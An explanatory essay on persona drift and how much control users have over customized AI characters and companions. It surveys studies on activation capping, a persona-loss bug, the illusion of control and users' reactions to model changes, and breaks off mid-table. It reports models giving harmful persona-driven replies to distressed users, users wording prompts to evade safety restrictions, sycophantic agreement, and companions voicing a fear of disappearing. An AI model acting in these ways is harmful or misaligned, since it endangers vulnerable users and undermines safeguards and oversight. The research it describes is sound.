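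Other experiments do show gradual movement. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate controversial topics for 20 turns. When both debaters were copies of the same model, their replies started out much like those of other pairs, then settled into a style typical of that model. In mixed pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 drew its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the debate, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Each reply was also the latest message the other debater saw, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

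The cause of a slip may also depend on the model. Danilov and colleagues found that when users expressed strong emotion to the default Assistant, Gemma entered the immersive state immediately, while Llama drifted into it over several turns.

For the Assistant, the evidence suggests that the latest message has the stronger influence, while the conversation determines what that message is likely to be. For a custom character, Luz de Araujo and colleagues think that growing context dilutes the description, and their 100-round conversations do show a steady decline. Hobday's creator should therefore test him both at the start of a conversation and late in it, using practical questions as well as questions about his life.

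### Reminding the model who it is

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested whether repeating a character description helps if it loses influence. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, each played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. There were 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, and four judge models rated the student's symptoms on a clinical scale after every fourth turn.

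| What the software added | Reduction in drift |
|---|---|
| The full character description | 35–38% |
| A two-sentence reminder to stay in character | 22–27% |
| New instructions about the behaviours that had changed | 87% |

None of the three methods eliminated drift. Adding the text only after the ratings showed a problem worked no better than adding it on a fixed schedule. If the character drifted only because its description lost influence, repeating the full description might have helped more, but the software included it for only one reply at a time.

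The 87% may overstate the advantage of specific instructions. The model that wrote them was given the same symptom ratings that the researchers used to measure drift, so it could target those scores directly. In Hobday's case, the equivalent would be software that detects longer sentences and tells the model to shorten them. That would fix his sentence length, but he might still make judgements as the Assistant would.

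Ding and colleagues found a similar result with the Assistant. A reminder of about 78 tokens brought nearly every model's replies close to the top score. The reminder described the model as an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, which is almost the answer the judges were looking for.

### Keeping the Assistant within limits

People who can change a model's activations have another option. *The Assistant Axis* introduces activation capping, which changes an activation only when it falls too far from the Assistant:

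$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

- $h$ is the activation at one layer.
- $v$ is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1.
- $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the projection of $h$ onto $v$.
- $\tau$ is the lowest projection allowed.

Suppose the projection is 2 and the floor is 5. The difference is −3, so the minimum of the difference and 0 is −3. Subtracting −3 times $v$ adds 3 times $v$, which raises the projection to 5. If the projection were 7, the difference would be 2, the minimum would be 0, and the activation would stay the same.

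If the activation had only two numbers, $v$ could be (1, 0) and $h$ could be (2, 4). Capping would change $h$ to (5, 4). The second number stays the same because it has nothing to do with the axis. Ordinary steering would also push activations that are already close to the Assistant.

The researchers set the floor near the default Assistant's average position. Capping one layer was not enough, so they capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested the models on 1,100 prompts that combine a harmful request with a persona likely to comply. Capping cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60%, though Anthropic's summary gives roughly 50%. The researchers measured no loss of ability on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. They chose the layers and floor by comparing many combinations on these same tests, so the benefit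 might be smaller on new prompts.

They also applied capping and replayed the user messages from some of the worst conversations. Qwen no longer encouraged the user who believed they were awakening it. In another conversation, Llama had presented itself as a distressed user's companion and eventually endorsed their wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it recognized the distress and suggested contact with other people. These are individual cases with simulated users, and the researchers did not test reasoning models or leading commercial models.

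Capping could work poorly for a custom character. With the floor near the Assistant's average, the software would correct any character well below it, even a harmless one. Sarcasm, irreverence and flippancy are among the traits least like Llama's default persona, and Hobday has some of each. Anthropic also reports that steering models towards the Assistant made them more resistant to role-play prompts.

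The one detailed example is more encouraging, because a capped Qwen still accepted the role of the information broker but refused the user's harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives. Hobday might likewise keep his name and history, but it is unknown whether he would stay blunt, because none of the four benchmarks measured role-play. A provider that wants both safe conversations and convincing characters would need to measure role-play before capping the model in a companion app.

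### The agent that stopped speaking as Paul

A character can also disappear because the software stops sending the model the character's description. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, October 2026) examines a personal agent called Paul that ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked to its user through the chat service Discord. Between conversations, software sent the agent automatic "heartbeat" messages telling it to check whether anything needed attention. In February 2026, the user greeted Paul as usual. The agent referred to Paul as someone else and said it had no direct access to Discord.

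Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repeated heartbeats had gradually displaced the character. He tested this 46 times with Paul's description in the system prompt, and once replayed the original conversation word for word, but the agent never failed.

The fault was in the program that connected the agent to the model. It added Paul's description to the system prompt when a session started, but left it out whenever the session resumed. In one reconstruction, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second. The model still had the earlier conversation, including its own replies as Paul, but the system prompt no longer included any instruction to be Paul.

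Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault. The agent failed in 37 of 40 sessions without the description and in none of 20 with it. A single heartbeat was enough to cause failure in all ten sessions that had only one, so the failure rate could be no higher with 15. This is evidence against a gradual build-up, at least for this fault. When he put the description back, the agent spoke as Paul again in all ten sessions he tested.

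The agent sometimes stayed in character after losing the description. It did so in all 20 sessions where it had just talked with a person and the conversation was full of details about Paul, so recent text could evidently support the persona for a while. After an automatic message that said nothing about Paul, the model returned to its default. The comparison changed both the sender and the content of the message, so it can't show which mattered.

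In the original incident, the user objected that they were reading the agent's messages on Discord, and the agent seemed to recover. The same objection restored normal conversation in only 13 of 37 failed sessions. When Fraile Navarro asked recovered agents, "who am I talking to right now?", only one of 18 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that still had the description. He revised the scoring after the people and models classifying the replies disagreed, but the original scoring gave a similar result, with none of the 18 answering as Paul compared with 15 of the 17.

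He describes this as a difference between representing an identity and enacting it. The model still had information about Paul and could use it in conversation, but its "I" referred to Claude. When he left Paul's name out of the greeting, all ten agents identified themselves as Claude when asked, though none had shown any obvious problem. The boat owner could have a sensible exchange about her pump without noticing that the model was no longer speaking as Hobday.

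The experiments cover one model and one set of software, and the name an agent gives when asked is only one sign of which persona is speaking. But others had reported the same fault. OpenClaw, the agent software Paul's system was built on, now sends the description on every turn by default, though older versions and a legacy mode still leave it out.

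## Why do users feel that they control the character?

Paul's user realized something was wrong because the agent spoke of Paul as someone else. Most users get no such clue and have to judge from ordinary replies whether a character is behaving as they specified. Perceived control is how far a person feels able to determine what the character does, while actual control is how far the character's behaviour changes in the way the person specified.

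Suppose an app lets the boat owner set Len Hobday's bluntness from 1 to 5, and she moves it from 2 to 5. A researcher can measure her perceived control by asking how much control she feels she has. To measure her actual control, the researcher has to ask Hobday the same questions many times at both settings and compare the answers. If his sentences get shorter but he still recommends the same pump, she controls his manner but not his advice. She can't easily discover this herself, because she sees one reply at a time. User studies mostly measure the feeling of control and machine-learning experiments measure the behaviour, so comparing perceived with actual control requires both kinds of research.

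### The user as a source

The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar set out the agency model of customization in *Self as source* (2008). People who customize a website help decide what appears on it, as an editor does for a newspaper, and so become one of its sources. According to the model, this gives them a sense of agency, the feeling of having caused what they see, which makes them like the content more.

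*When self is the source* reports an experiment with 146 people on how this feeling affects persuasion. Those who felt strongly that they were the source examined messages less systematically. They also considered the topic more important and were more willing to follow the advice, apparently because the customized material felt like part of their identity. If the same is true of chatbots, the boat owner may be more willing to buy a pump on Hobday's advice if she wrote his profile herself.

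Lee, Hua and Alayoubi, supervised by Sundar, tested the model on Google's chatbot Gemini in *Unveiling the Nature of Generative AI Customization*. They had 194 people each ask Gemini four set questions about controversial health topics. One group did not customize the answers, a second could explore the customization options, and a third had to use them. Customization increased people's sense of control. Those who felt more in control were more satisfied, found Gemini more credible and had a stronger intention to check its answers.

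The researchers had expected credibility to make people less inclined to check. Their result seems to conflict with the earlier experiment, but intending to check differs from checking. They had also chosen questions likely to make people suspect misinformation. They randomly assigned people to customize or not, but could not assign the feeling of control, so its link with satisfaction is a correlation.

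*Shorter and Simpler* (2025), the published version of the experiment, explains that the options made answers shorter or longer. People could see that these controls worked, though the experiment had nothing to do with character. Shortening an answer doesn't make it more reliable, so the rise in credibility suggests that a justified feeling of control over one thing can affect how people judge another.

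### Langer's lottery tickets

People may also feel in control of things they cannot influence. Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, defined the illusion as expecting personal success more strongly than the odds justify. She predicted that it would appear when a game of chance had features of a game of skill: choice, familiarity, involvement or competition.

*Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes Langer's best-known experiment. Office workers bought $1 lottery tickets, which were cards with pictures of football players. Twenty-seven people chose their own card. The experimenter gave each of the other 26 a card that matched one chosen by someone in the first group. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. Those who had chosen their card asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked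 for $1.96.

Users make choices and become involved when they fill in a form to create a character, and the character soon becomes familiar. Unlike choices in a lottery, a written profile does change what the model is likely to write. Creating a character is therefore more like playing poker, where, as Clark and Wohl point out, skill affects the result but players still overestimate their own.

The famous lottery result is open to doubt. People may have wanted more money for a card because they liked the player on it, or because they would regret selling a winner they had picked themselves. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) cites a 1995 paper by Kühberger and colleagues, whose four attempts to reproduce findings of this kind all failed.

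Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people. In most of them, choosing made no difference when the options were equivalent. Two experiments also included options that differed, to check that the measures could detect an effect. People either bet part of a 50-cent bonus on a lottery number or predicted how much they would like a chocolate, on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Options | People who chose | People who did not choose |
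|---|---|---|
| Lottery numbers with equal odds | $0.18 bet | $0.18 bet |
| Lottery numbers with different odds | $0.25 bet | $0.20 bet |
| Chocolates without labels | 6.37 | 6.19 |
| Chocolates labelled by flavour | 7.84 | 6.04 |

Choice increased confidence only when it let people get something better.

In a few later experiments, people who picked one of several identical boxes did rate it as more likely to contain a prize than people who were assigned one. With three boxes, the average estimate was 35.6% for a chosen box and 32.1% for an assigned one. Klusowski and colleagues found that beliefs people held before choosing explained the difference.

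Suppose 80 out of 100 people think three boxes are equally likely to win, while the other 20 give the middle box a 50% chance and the others 25% each. If everyone chooses a box, those 20 take the middle one, and people give their chosen box a 36.7% chance on average. If the boxes are assigned at random, the average is 33.3%. The choosers are more confident, although choosing changed no one's mind. In their last two experiments, Klusowski and colleagues compared estimates made before and after the choice, and choosing did not make people more confident in their favourite box.

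Clark and Wohl accept that choosing alone changes very little, but they think it can strengthen beliefs people already hold, such as the belief that a family birthday is a lucky lottery number. Choosing could similarly strengthen a user's existing belief that a good description makes a chatbot wise.

### Choosing a companion or receiving one

In *Tailoring Your AI Friend*, Chen used a similar design with companion chatbots. In one group, 85 people chose a chatbot's name, gender and personality. Another 82 people received chatbots at random from the combinations the first group had chosen, which is called a yoked control.

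Customization had positive indirect effects on people's opinion of the chatbot, their enjoyment and their intention to use it again. These effects were indirect because they worked through the feeling of having customized the chatbot, a sense of control, a sense of identity, perceived similarity to the chatbot, and how far it departed from expectations. Indirect effects alone do not show that people who customized their chatbots liked them more overall.

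The yoked design gives both groups much the same chatbots. If most people who choose a character pick a cheerful woman called Mia, most people in the other group talk to her too, so her popularity can't explain a difference between the groups.

The design can't hold constant how well each chatbot suits its user. Suppose half the people in the study prefer a blunt character and half a gentle one, and everyone rates their preferred kind 6 out of 7 and the other kind 4. The people who choose all get the kind they prefer, so their average rating is 6. Only half of those who don't choose get the kind they prefer, so their average is 5. Choosing then appears to raise ratings by one point, even if the act of choosing has no effect.

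A better test would start by asking everyone what they wanted. Some people would then choose their chatbot, and the rest would be given the one they had described, without being told why. If the choosers still felt more in control, the act of choosing would be the likely reason. For now, the evidence favours the simpler explanation that people value choice because it gets them a character they like.

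### Settings that do nothing

Controls that have no effect offer a cleaner test. Clark and Wohl describe a study of patients with panic disorder who breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can cause intense anxiety. Patients who believed they could lower the carbon dioxide with a dial felt less anxious and had fewer panic symptoms, although the dial did nothing.

Vaccaro and colleagues studied social media feeds in a 2018 paper also called *The Illusion of Control*. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed did not match their expectations, they often blamed themselves, even if the setting was random.

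A character's personality is hard to check, like the outcome in both of these cases. Because the software draws words at random, the next reply will differ from the last even if nothing has changed. Suppose Hobday opens with a flat "No" 31% of the time and otherwise hedges, and the bluntness slider does nothing. The chance that he hedges before the boat owner moves the slider and says "No" afterwards is 0.69 × 0.31, or about 21%, so about one user in five would see the change they expected on the first try.

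Settings that the model ignores can still matter to the user. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing Emotional Support*, built a website called ChatLab, where people could describe a chatbot, edit the resulting prompt, and choose a voice and an emoji avatar. The 22 participants, all in mainland China and at least moderately lonely, used it for seven to ten days and created 118 personas. All but three participants chose avatars for both the chatbot and themselves.

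The participants understood that the model would not react to the mood of an emoji. Even so, after a stranger chased and insulted him, one participant gave himself a sad face and the chatbot an angry one, hoping for a fiery response. Another said a friendly avatar reminded her that the chatbot was kind. With an angry one, she said, she would imagine it was frustrated, so the avatar affected how she read the replies but not the replies themselves.

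These are not quite placebos, because the participants were not deceived. Neither study tested a fake personality slider, so it is unknown whether one would raise satisfaction as the fake feed settings did.

### Hearing the change at once

Most ways of customizing a character have an effect, and users notice the voice first. One ChatLab participant said that the chatbot spoke like a father when she made it a father, and like a husband when she made it a husband. Its word choice and the kind of emotional support it gave her both changed, so she was right to feel that she controlled how it spoke.

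The same study shows the limits of that control. One participant wanted to rehearse an argument with an irritable academic supervisor, but the chatbot stayed too calm. Another tried to create a quarrelsome, disrespectful roommate. A young woman whose family had favoured boys played a spoiled son and asked the chatbot to be a mother who neglected her daughters, but the mother it played treated all her children fairly. She found this comforting and said it gave her a new view of family life.

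These failures match the experiments in which models played villains badly and changed their voice more readily than their choices. A user notices the new voice in the first reply, which gives her reason to believe the instructions worked, but she may need a long scene to find out that the character won't behave cruelly.

### What people think their instructions do

In 2023, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched ten people with little experience writing prompts try to improve a chatbot that guided cooks through a recipe. Many of them judged an instruction by one or two conversations and phrased it as they would for a person. Models now follow instructions much better, so the participants' failures are mostly of historical interest. But it is still a mistake to judge an instruction by a single reply from any model that draws its words at random.

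The more recent evidence is mostly users' reports about their own chatbots. In *I wanted it to feel more personal*, Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026) questioned 169 people in the United States and Britain who had customized an AI in some lasting way. Most used ChatGPT and only 5% used Character.AI, so the answers are more about assistants whose manner users had adjusted than about characters with a life story.

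About 70% had changed their settings after they thought they had finished, because the result disappointed them. One user tried to stop the AI from agreeing with everything and called it "quite resistant to my instructions". Others were more confident. One told the AI to check its answers two or three times against credible sources, and another credited a customized system with accuracy above 90%.

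Skjuve and colleagues did not test any of these systems, so they can't say whether customization made them more accurate. An instruction to cite sources will probably produce more citations, but the claims may be no truer. The researchers suspect that people trust an AI more because they set its rules themselves.

They call the wider problem pseudo-autonomy, in which people feel that they are shaping the AI while the provider still controls important parts of its behaviour. Users may also be unable to tell which behaviour they caused. If Hobday warns the boat owner about carbon monoxide, she may think he did so because she told him to be frank, although the provider's safety rules would have produced the warning anyway.

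In the same survey, 41% of participants had involved the AI in customizing itself. One reasoned that the AI knew more about itself than he did. A model can be good at improving a prompt's wording, but its descriptions of itself are a poor guide to its behaviour, as in the questionnaire experiments.

### Effort and ownership

In another of Langer's experiments, everybody received a lottery ticket with three numbers. Some people learned one number at a time over several days, and others learned all three at once. On the day of the draw, she offered to exchange each ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Of the people who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept the original ticket, compared with 32% of the others.

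The more involved group was also more confident of winning. But Clark and Wohl list other reasons to refuse the exchange, including that people get attached to what they own and don't want to waste what they have put in. All of these could apply to someone who has spent a weekend on Hobday's biography.

Many people in the 2026 survey took pride in having made something of their own, and one compared the feeling to watching children do well at school. Some felt responsible for maintaining the AI or for continuing to use it. Skjuve and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Song and colleagues in which people who had customized an AI felt more ownership and were more forgiving of its mistakes.

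This is good evidence that customization goes with a feeling of ownership, but people can feel that a character is theirs without feeling that they control it. Forgiveness may connect the two feelings, because a user who excuses Hobday's lapses will remember the character as more obedient than it was in the transcripts. But effort can also make people aware of how little they control, since repeated corrections are a sign that a character isn't behaving as it should. People were surveyed only once, after the fact, so the results can't show whether effort created the attachment or attached people made more effort.

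### Performers and directors

*Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22,374 discussions from Reddit's Character.AI forum, from October 2022 to March 2025. The researchers developed categories by hand and had GPT-4o mini apply them to the whole collection. Its labels agreed reasonably well with theirs, except on emotion.

Users have been described as both performers and directors. As performers, they play a role themselves, sometimes one very unlike their everyday identity. As directors, they decide how the other character should behave. One user complained that a character kept watching and thinking instead of eating his steak, so the user wrote the character's actions instead.

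Character.AI users can delete messages, edit the character's replies and ask for new ones, which gives them real control that people in an ordinary conversation don't have. Suppose Hobday stays in character in 40% of his replies. A user who generates five versions of a reply has a 92% chance of getting at least one that is in character (1 − 0.6⁵). If she always keeps one of those when she can, Hobday will seem very consistent in the finished transcript, even though each new reply is still only 40% likely to be in character.

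Users on the forum often say that they are "training" a character when they write a long definition, supply sample dialogue or edit a reply. Some think that short, lazy messages teach it to be lazy too. They are right to expect these things to affect later replies in the current conversation, because the text, including any edits, stays in the context. But none of it changes the model's parameters while they chat.

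Another user thought that characters had become domineering because other people had typed their wildest fantasies into the chats. This could happen if a provider trains on conversations, but romantic fiction already contains enough domineering men to explain the behaviour. One user specified that a character was 5 feet 3 inches tall and shorter than the user, who was 5 feet 5, but the model followed the habits of the genre and wrote that he "towers over you".

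About 23% of all forum posts concerned characters keeping track of the conversation, often because a character had forgotten something or contradicted itself. Some users reminded the character, including one who wrote a summary every four messages. Others settled for less than they had asked for. One user had described her own persona as having an hourglass figure and a tummy, and she counted it as a partial win when the character mentioned only her curves.

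Forum posters are probably more involved than most users and more likely to have complaints, so these numbers are not failure rates. They do show that users can run into frequent failures and still feel strongly that they direct the story. Repairing the story may be part of why many users feel like its author.

### Characters that resemble their users

Users may feel that they control a character that seems to think as they do, because it says what they would have said. Three ChatLab participants created versions of themselves, including one who asked the chatbot to talk to her as her shadow. In Chen's experiment, customizing the chatbot led participants to like it more, partly because they saw it as more similar to themselves.

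Mirroring can't be the main explanation for most people in the 2026 survey, since only 10% wanted an AI that worked as an extension of themselves. Eighty-three percent wanted more practical help, 40% wanted emotional support or companionship, and 19% wanted more disagreement. One participant said that talking to the AI felt like "a conversation in my own head", but also made the AI colder and less like a friend to feel more in control.

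It also matters whether the user or the system does the matching. *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025) distinguishes adaptability, in which the user makes the changes, from adaptivity, in which the system imitates the user unasked. If Hobday gradually adopts the boat owner's phrases, he may feel more like her creation even though she did nothing to cause the change. Unrequested imitation can also make a character seem incoherent, because a retired engineer who starts to write like his customer no longer fits her description of him.

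Agreement is a more serious form of mirroring. Skjuve and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training models to be warm made them less accurate and more likely to confirm users' mistaken beliefs. Written instructions to be warm might have a weaker effect than training. Still, a user who asks for warmth and gets agreement could easily conclude that the character shares her judgement when it is only repeating what she said.

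### When control makes a character less convincing

*Customizing Robot Personality* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a drawback to letting users customize a character, which could give providers a reason to limit it. At a museum in Chicago, 79 visitors planned a party with a talking robot, either a small humanoid or a wheeled machine with an arm. About half could set each of the robot's Big Five personality traits to low, medium or high. The others never saw the controls, and their robot's traits all stayed at medium. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the dialogue for both robots.

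The table shows average ratings on seven-point scales, adjusted for participants' age, gender and experience with AI.

| Rating | Adjustable personality | Fixed personality |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like social qualities | 3.87 | 4.64 |
| Authenticity | 4.09 | 5.40 |
| Agency | 5.14 | 5.96 |
| Rapport | 5.80 | 5.31 |

People who could adjust the robot saw it as less of a social being. On two of the three measures, the difference came mainly from the humanoid, which scored 3.60 for human-like social qualities with the controls and 5.13 without them. One participant was uncomfortable deciding how the robot would treat her. The controls also increased rapport, and this gain came from the wheeled robot, which scored 6.05 with them and 4.72 without. Several of its users said they had wanted to make it more human. The controls did not significantly affect enjoyment, attachment or the intention to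 use the robot again.

The experiment can't show that control itself caused these effects. Chen matched the personalities in the two groups, but Zhang and colleagues did not, so people with the controls mostly talked to a different character from the bland medium one. An extreme personality could seem less authentic even if nobody had chosen it. Participants could also adjust the robot between stages of the conversation, which may have drawn more attention to the controls than a single set-up form would. The study measured what people thought of the robot, but not how much control they felt. It is also uncertain how the results apply to a chatbot without a body.

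Some users used their control to create a partner who would seem independent of it. Several ChatLab participants instructed the chatbot to have thoughts of its own, and one told it to speak its mind because he wanted to hear the truth. In the 2026 survey, a participant who had asked the AI about its own personality and appearance explained that this was a relationship and not a dictatorship.

That may be hardest to achieve when a character's opinion matters. The boat owner might value Hobday's opinion of her pump because he sticks to it when she objects. If she knows that moving a slider would produce the opposite opinion, she has less reason to take either opinion seriously.

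## What happens to that control when the provider changes the model?

Suppose the boat owner has talked to Len Hobday for a year and has finally made him as blunt as she wants. Then the provider replaces the model. Her instructions are the same, but they now have to move a different model away from its default persona, the Assistant. If the new model starts out more firmly in that persona, the same instructions will move it less, so the update could undo most of her work.

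Providers can also change a character without retiring a model. In January 2026, OpenAI updated the system prompt that sets GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September 2025 OpenAI confirmed ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. People who have talked to one character for months are the most likely to notice such changes.

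### Discovering a companion or specifying one

*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied people in close relationships with general-purpose chatbots, mostly ChatGPT. The study analysed 41,867 posts and comments from the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, surveyed 43 people and interviewed 13. Only 23% of survey respondents had been looking for a relationship when they started, while more had wanted entertainment, emotional support or help with work.

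Some participants preferred to discover who their companion was. They let the chatbot choose its own name, and one described a companion who changed names until he "stabilized as his own self". They did this partly out of respect for what they saw as the companion's own choices. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an earlier analysis of the same forum, found that users worried about "forcing" a companion into romance, even though they knew it was a program. Participants also valued companions who disagreed with them, and several remembered being "called out" by one as a milestone.

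Other participants specified the character they wanted. One asked for humour and reflection, and another began with role-play based on a television character. Still others gave no explicit description but expected consistent conversation to make the companion distinct from the default chatbot.

People who discover a companion still steer it with everything they type. One participant thought her companion flirted because she did, and another participant's companion named itself after some of her traits. These users have no record of which words had which effect. If the model changes, they have no description to give the new one unless they write one at that point.

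Lee and colleagues used a clustering algorithm, which groups people with similar answers, to sort the survey respondents by their willingness to steer:

- People with high openness to steering did it directly, for example by asking the companion for a particular behaviour.
- People with mixed openness preferred indirect methods or a change of model. One readily moved his companion when new restrictions changed how it behaved.
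- People with low openness did little steering. One encouraged her companion to define his own identity and hesitated to control him.

Respondents overall leaned towards leaving the companion alone. The three groups are rough because they are based on only 43 people, and Lee and colleagues warn that some participants did not fit neatly into any of them.

### Instructions, memory documents and anchor phrases

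Several people who had let a companion develop through conversation later recorded its personality in custom instructions. They usually revised the text with the chatbot, and in one case the chatbot wrote it. The instructions then served to stabilize a character that nobody had planned.

Many also kept memory documents, which recorded milestones, past discussions and facts about the companion and the user. Some stored these in ChatGPT and others in Google Docs or a note-taking app. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text, users regularly had to delete old entries. One participant saved a statement in which her companion described himself as "wire-borne". She said, "I keep that document in case I need to remind him."

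Most interviewees also used anchor phrases, which are words, jokes or small rituals from earlier conversations that they repeated after an update to bring the companion back. Lee and colleagues say these phrases tie the personality to a stable point in the model's internal activity, but they did not measure that activity. A simpler explanation is that the phrases add evidence about which character is speaking.

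That evidence may restore less than it seems to. Suppose the boat owner and Hobday always end a chat with "Mind the bilge", and the phrase is in her memory document. A new model can give the right reply by following the document, then slip out of character and offer her three pumps to compare. Similarly, the agent that lost its description of Paul used facts about him but no longer spoke as him.

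The most common methods in the survey were writing behaviour guidelines and asking the model in conversation to change. People were more reluctant to edit memories or delete conversations. Some participants also worded messages or instructions to avoid safety restrictions. One tried to get the anchor word "sunflower" into Claude's training data, which a single user has little chance of doing.

Respondents reported steering more after an update had harmed their companion, so losing control led many of them to put in more effort. They also reported steering more after joining a community where people shared advice.

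The companion chatbots' own replies encouraged some of this work. They included requests for memory documents, memory documents written unprompted, and statements about a fear of disappearing. Participants took these replies as signs of an instinct for self-preservation, but a model could also produce them because they suit a character whose partner has just told him that an update is coming. In either case, people often felt closer to the companion afterwards and had another reason to save it.

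### The forum before and after GPT-5

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days. Lee and colleagues examined how the language on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI changed around that date.

They used a dictionary of words that people had rated for valence and dominance. Valence is how pleasant a word is, so a word like "wedding" scores higher than "grief". Dominance is how much power or control a word conveys, so "command" scores higher than "helpless". For each day, the researchers averaged the scores of the words in that day's posts and comments. They then ran an interrupted time-series analysis, which fits one trend before an event and another after it. A standard version is:

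$$y_t = a + b\,t + c\,D_t + d\,(t - t_0)\,D_t$$

- $y_t$ is the average score on day $t$, and $t_0$ is the day of the release.
- $D_t$ is 0 before the release and 1 from then on.
- $a$ is the starting level, and $b$ is the daily trend before the release.
- $c$ is the immediate jump, and $d$ is the change in the daily trend.

The immediate change in both measures was fairly small, but their trends reversed, and the forum's language gradually became less pleasant and conveyed less control. Valence had been rising by 0.00017 a day and then fell by 0.00033 a day, while dominance went from rising by 0.00004 a day to falling by 0.00015.

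These changes are small. The dictionary's scores run from 0 to 1, and after 100 days at the new rate, valence would be 0.033 lower than on release day. Had the earlier trend continued, it would have been 0.017 higher, so the difference is 0.05.

Part of the fall may come from a change of subject. The share of discussion about model changes jumped at the release and then grew by about 0.09 percentage points a day. The language in those discussions was much more negative than in the rest of the forum. The average would therefore have fallen even if people wrote about their own companions as happily as before.

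The period also included changes other than GPT-5. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, and the switching of sensitive conversations to other models became public in September. Of the 20 topics the researchers identified, automatic switching to safety models had the lowest valence and also low dominance. A decline that starts slowly and gets worse fits a series of later disappointments at least as well as one event in August.

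The way the researchers collected posts may also have affected the trend. Reddit limits each query to 1,000 posts, so they combined the highest-rated posts with the newest ones, then added more from the same users. Older posts were therefore more likely to be included for their popularity, while recent posts could be included without being popular. If popular posts are more cheerful than ordinary ones, the language would seem to become less cheerful over time.

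A comparison with a similar forum that GPT-5 did not affect would help separate these causes. Without that comparison, the interviews are better evidence that the update mattered than the trend lines are, because people described in detail what they had lost.

### Who gets the credit and who gets the blame?

Respondents rated how much different parties controlled or influenced their relationship. They rated themselves highest, followed by the companion and then the company. The difference between their ratings of themselves and the company was statistically significant and moderate in size, but the difference between the companion and the company could have been due to chance.

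The question combined control with influence and asked about the relationship instead of the companion's behaviour, so the answers need not reflect an illusion of control, even though many of the users could do nothing to stop the update. The boat owner decides when to talk to Hobday, what to tell him and whether to take him elsewhere. She can fairly claim most of the influence over the relationship even if a new model has changed how he speaks.

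When a companion changed for the worse, participants generally blamed the company rather than the companion. They called their companions "censored" or "lobotomized", and after the move to GPT-5 they felt that their companions had less freedom to act. Their account is partly accurate. OpenAI chose the update, and when ChatGPT switched models mid-conversation, a different model wrote the reply.

The same explanation can also stop a user from noticing that the character is different. If she counts every blunt reply as Hobday and every cautious one as the company silencing him, she will never count a reply as evidence that he has changed. According to the persona selection model, there is no unchanged Hobday behind the cautious replies, because the new language model generates a character from the old text, and that character may be cautious.

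Not everyone disliked the change. One respondent was glad that a companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic", and another found GPT-5 less overblown.

Lee and colleagues received 502 survey responses and kept 43 after removing spam and answers that seemed unreliable. Most of the 43 came from members of companion communities, and 79% of the respondents were women. People who had lost interest after the update were less likely to be in those communities and answer. The study therefore gives good accounts of how committed users think, but it can't show how common their reactions are. It is also weak evidence that disruptions rarely ended a relationship.

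### Moving a companion to another provider

Many participants came to believe that OpenAI did not consider people like them, so they moved their companions to Claude, Grok, Gemini, Le Chat or a model on their own computer. They did this mainly by copying their custom instructions and memory documents. Each move was an informal test of what written instructions preserve, because the text stayed much the same while the model changed.

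Names, memories and favourite phrases transferred well to other models. One participant said her companion on Grok "still says all the same things", though he was "maybe a little less poetic". A man who moved his companion to Gemini had to accept that "he would be a little bit different".

The differences seemed to depend on the model. Participants described Claude as kind and understanding, but less spontaneous than their companions had been on GPT-4o. They complained that Grok behaved like a fraternity member, although some liked its looser restrictions. Researchers had found the same in earlier experiments, when they gave different models an identical character prompt.

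The boat owner's documents about Hobday would include his forty years at sea, her pump and "Mind the bilge", but probably not how long he waits before making a joke or how firmly he sticks to an opinion. Transcripts would preserve more of that than a summary because they work as sample dialogue, but the new model would still continue them in its own way.

These moves are an imperfect test because the users knew the model had changed. Someone who expects Claude to be gentle may notice gentle replies, and someone who spent a weekend on the transfer may want it to have worked. A better test would give both models the same documents and the same 20 messages, hide which model wrote each reply, and ask the user to pick her companion's reply from each pair. If she picked the old model's reply about ten times, as she would by guessing, the documents would have carried over everything she could recognize.

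In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the protest against GPT-4o's removal, written between 6 and 14 August 2025. One user wrote about a companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai found few stories of people moving to another service and argues that users could not move because they saw their companion as part of one particular model.

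Lee and colleagues collected their interviews and survey answers two to four months later, when people had had time to try other services. Their participants also disagreed strongly about whether a companion could exist on any platform. The two studies sampled different people at different times, so they don't show whether anyone changed their mind. A user who thinks of a companion as a set of traits and memories can try to move them to another service, while a user who identifies the companion with GPT-4o can only ask OpenAI to bring the model back.

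### What users could keep

Providers have disrupted large numbers of characters at least three times since 2023, for different reasons. The table draws on *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

| Change | What users kept | What they could get back |
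|---|---|---|
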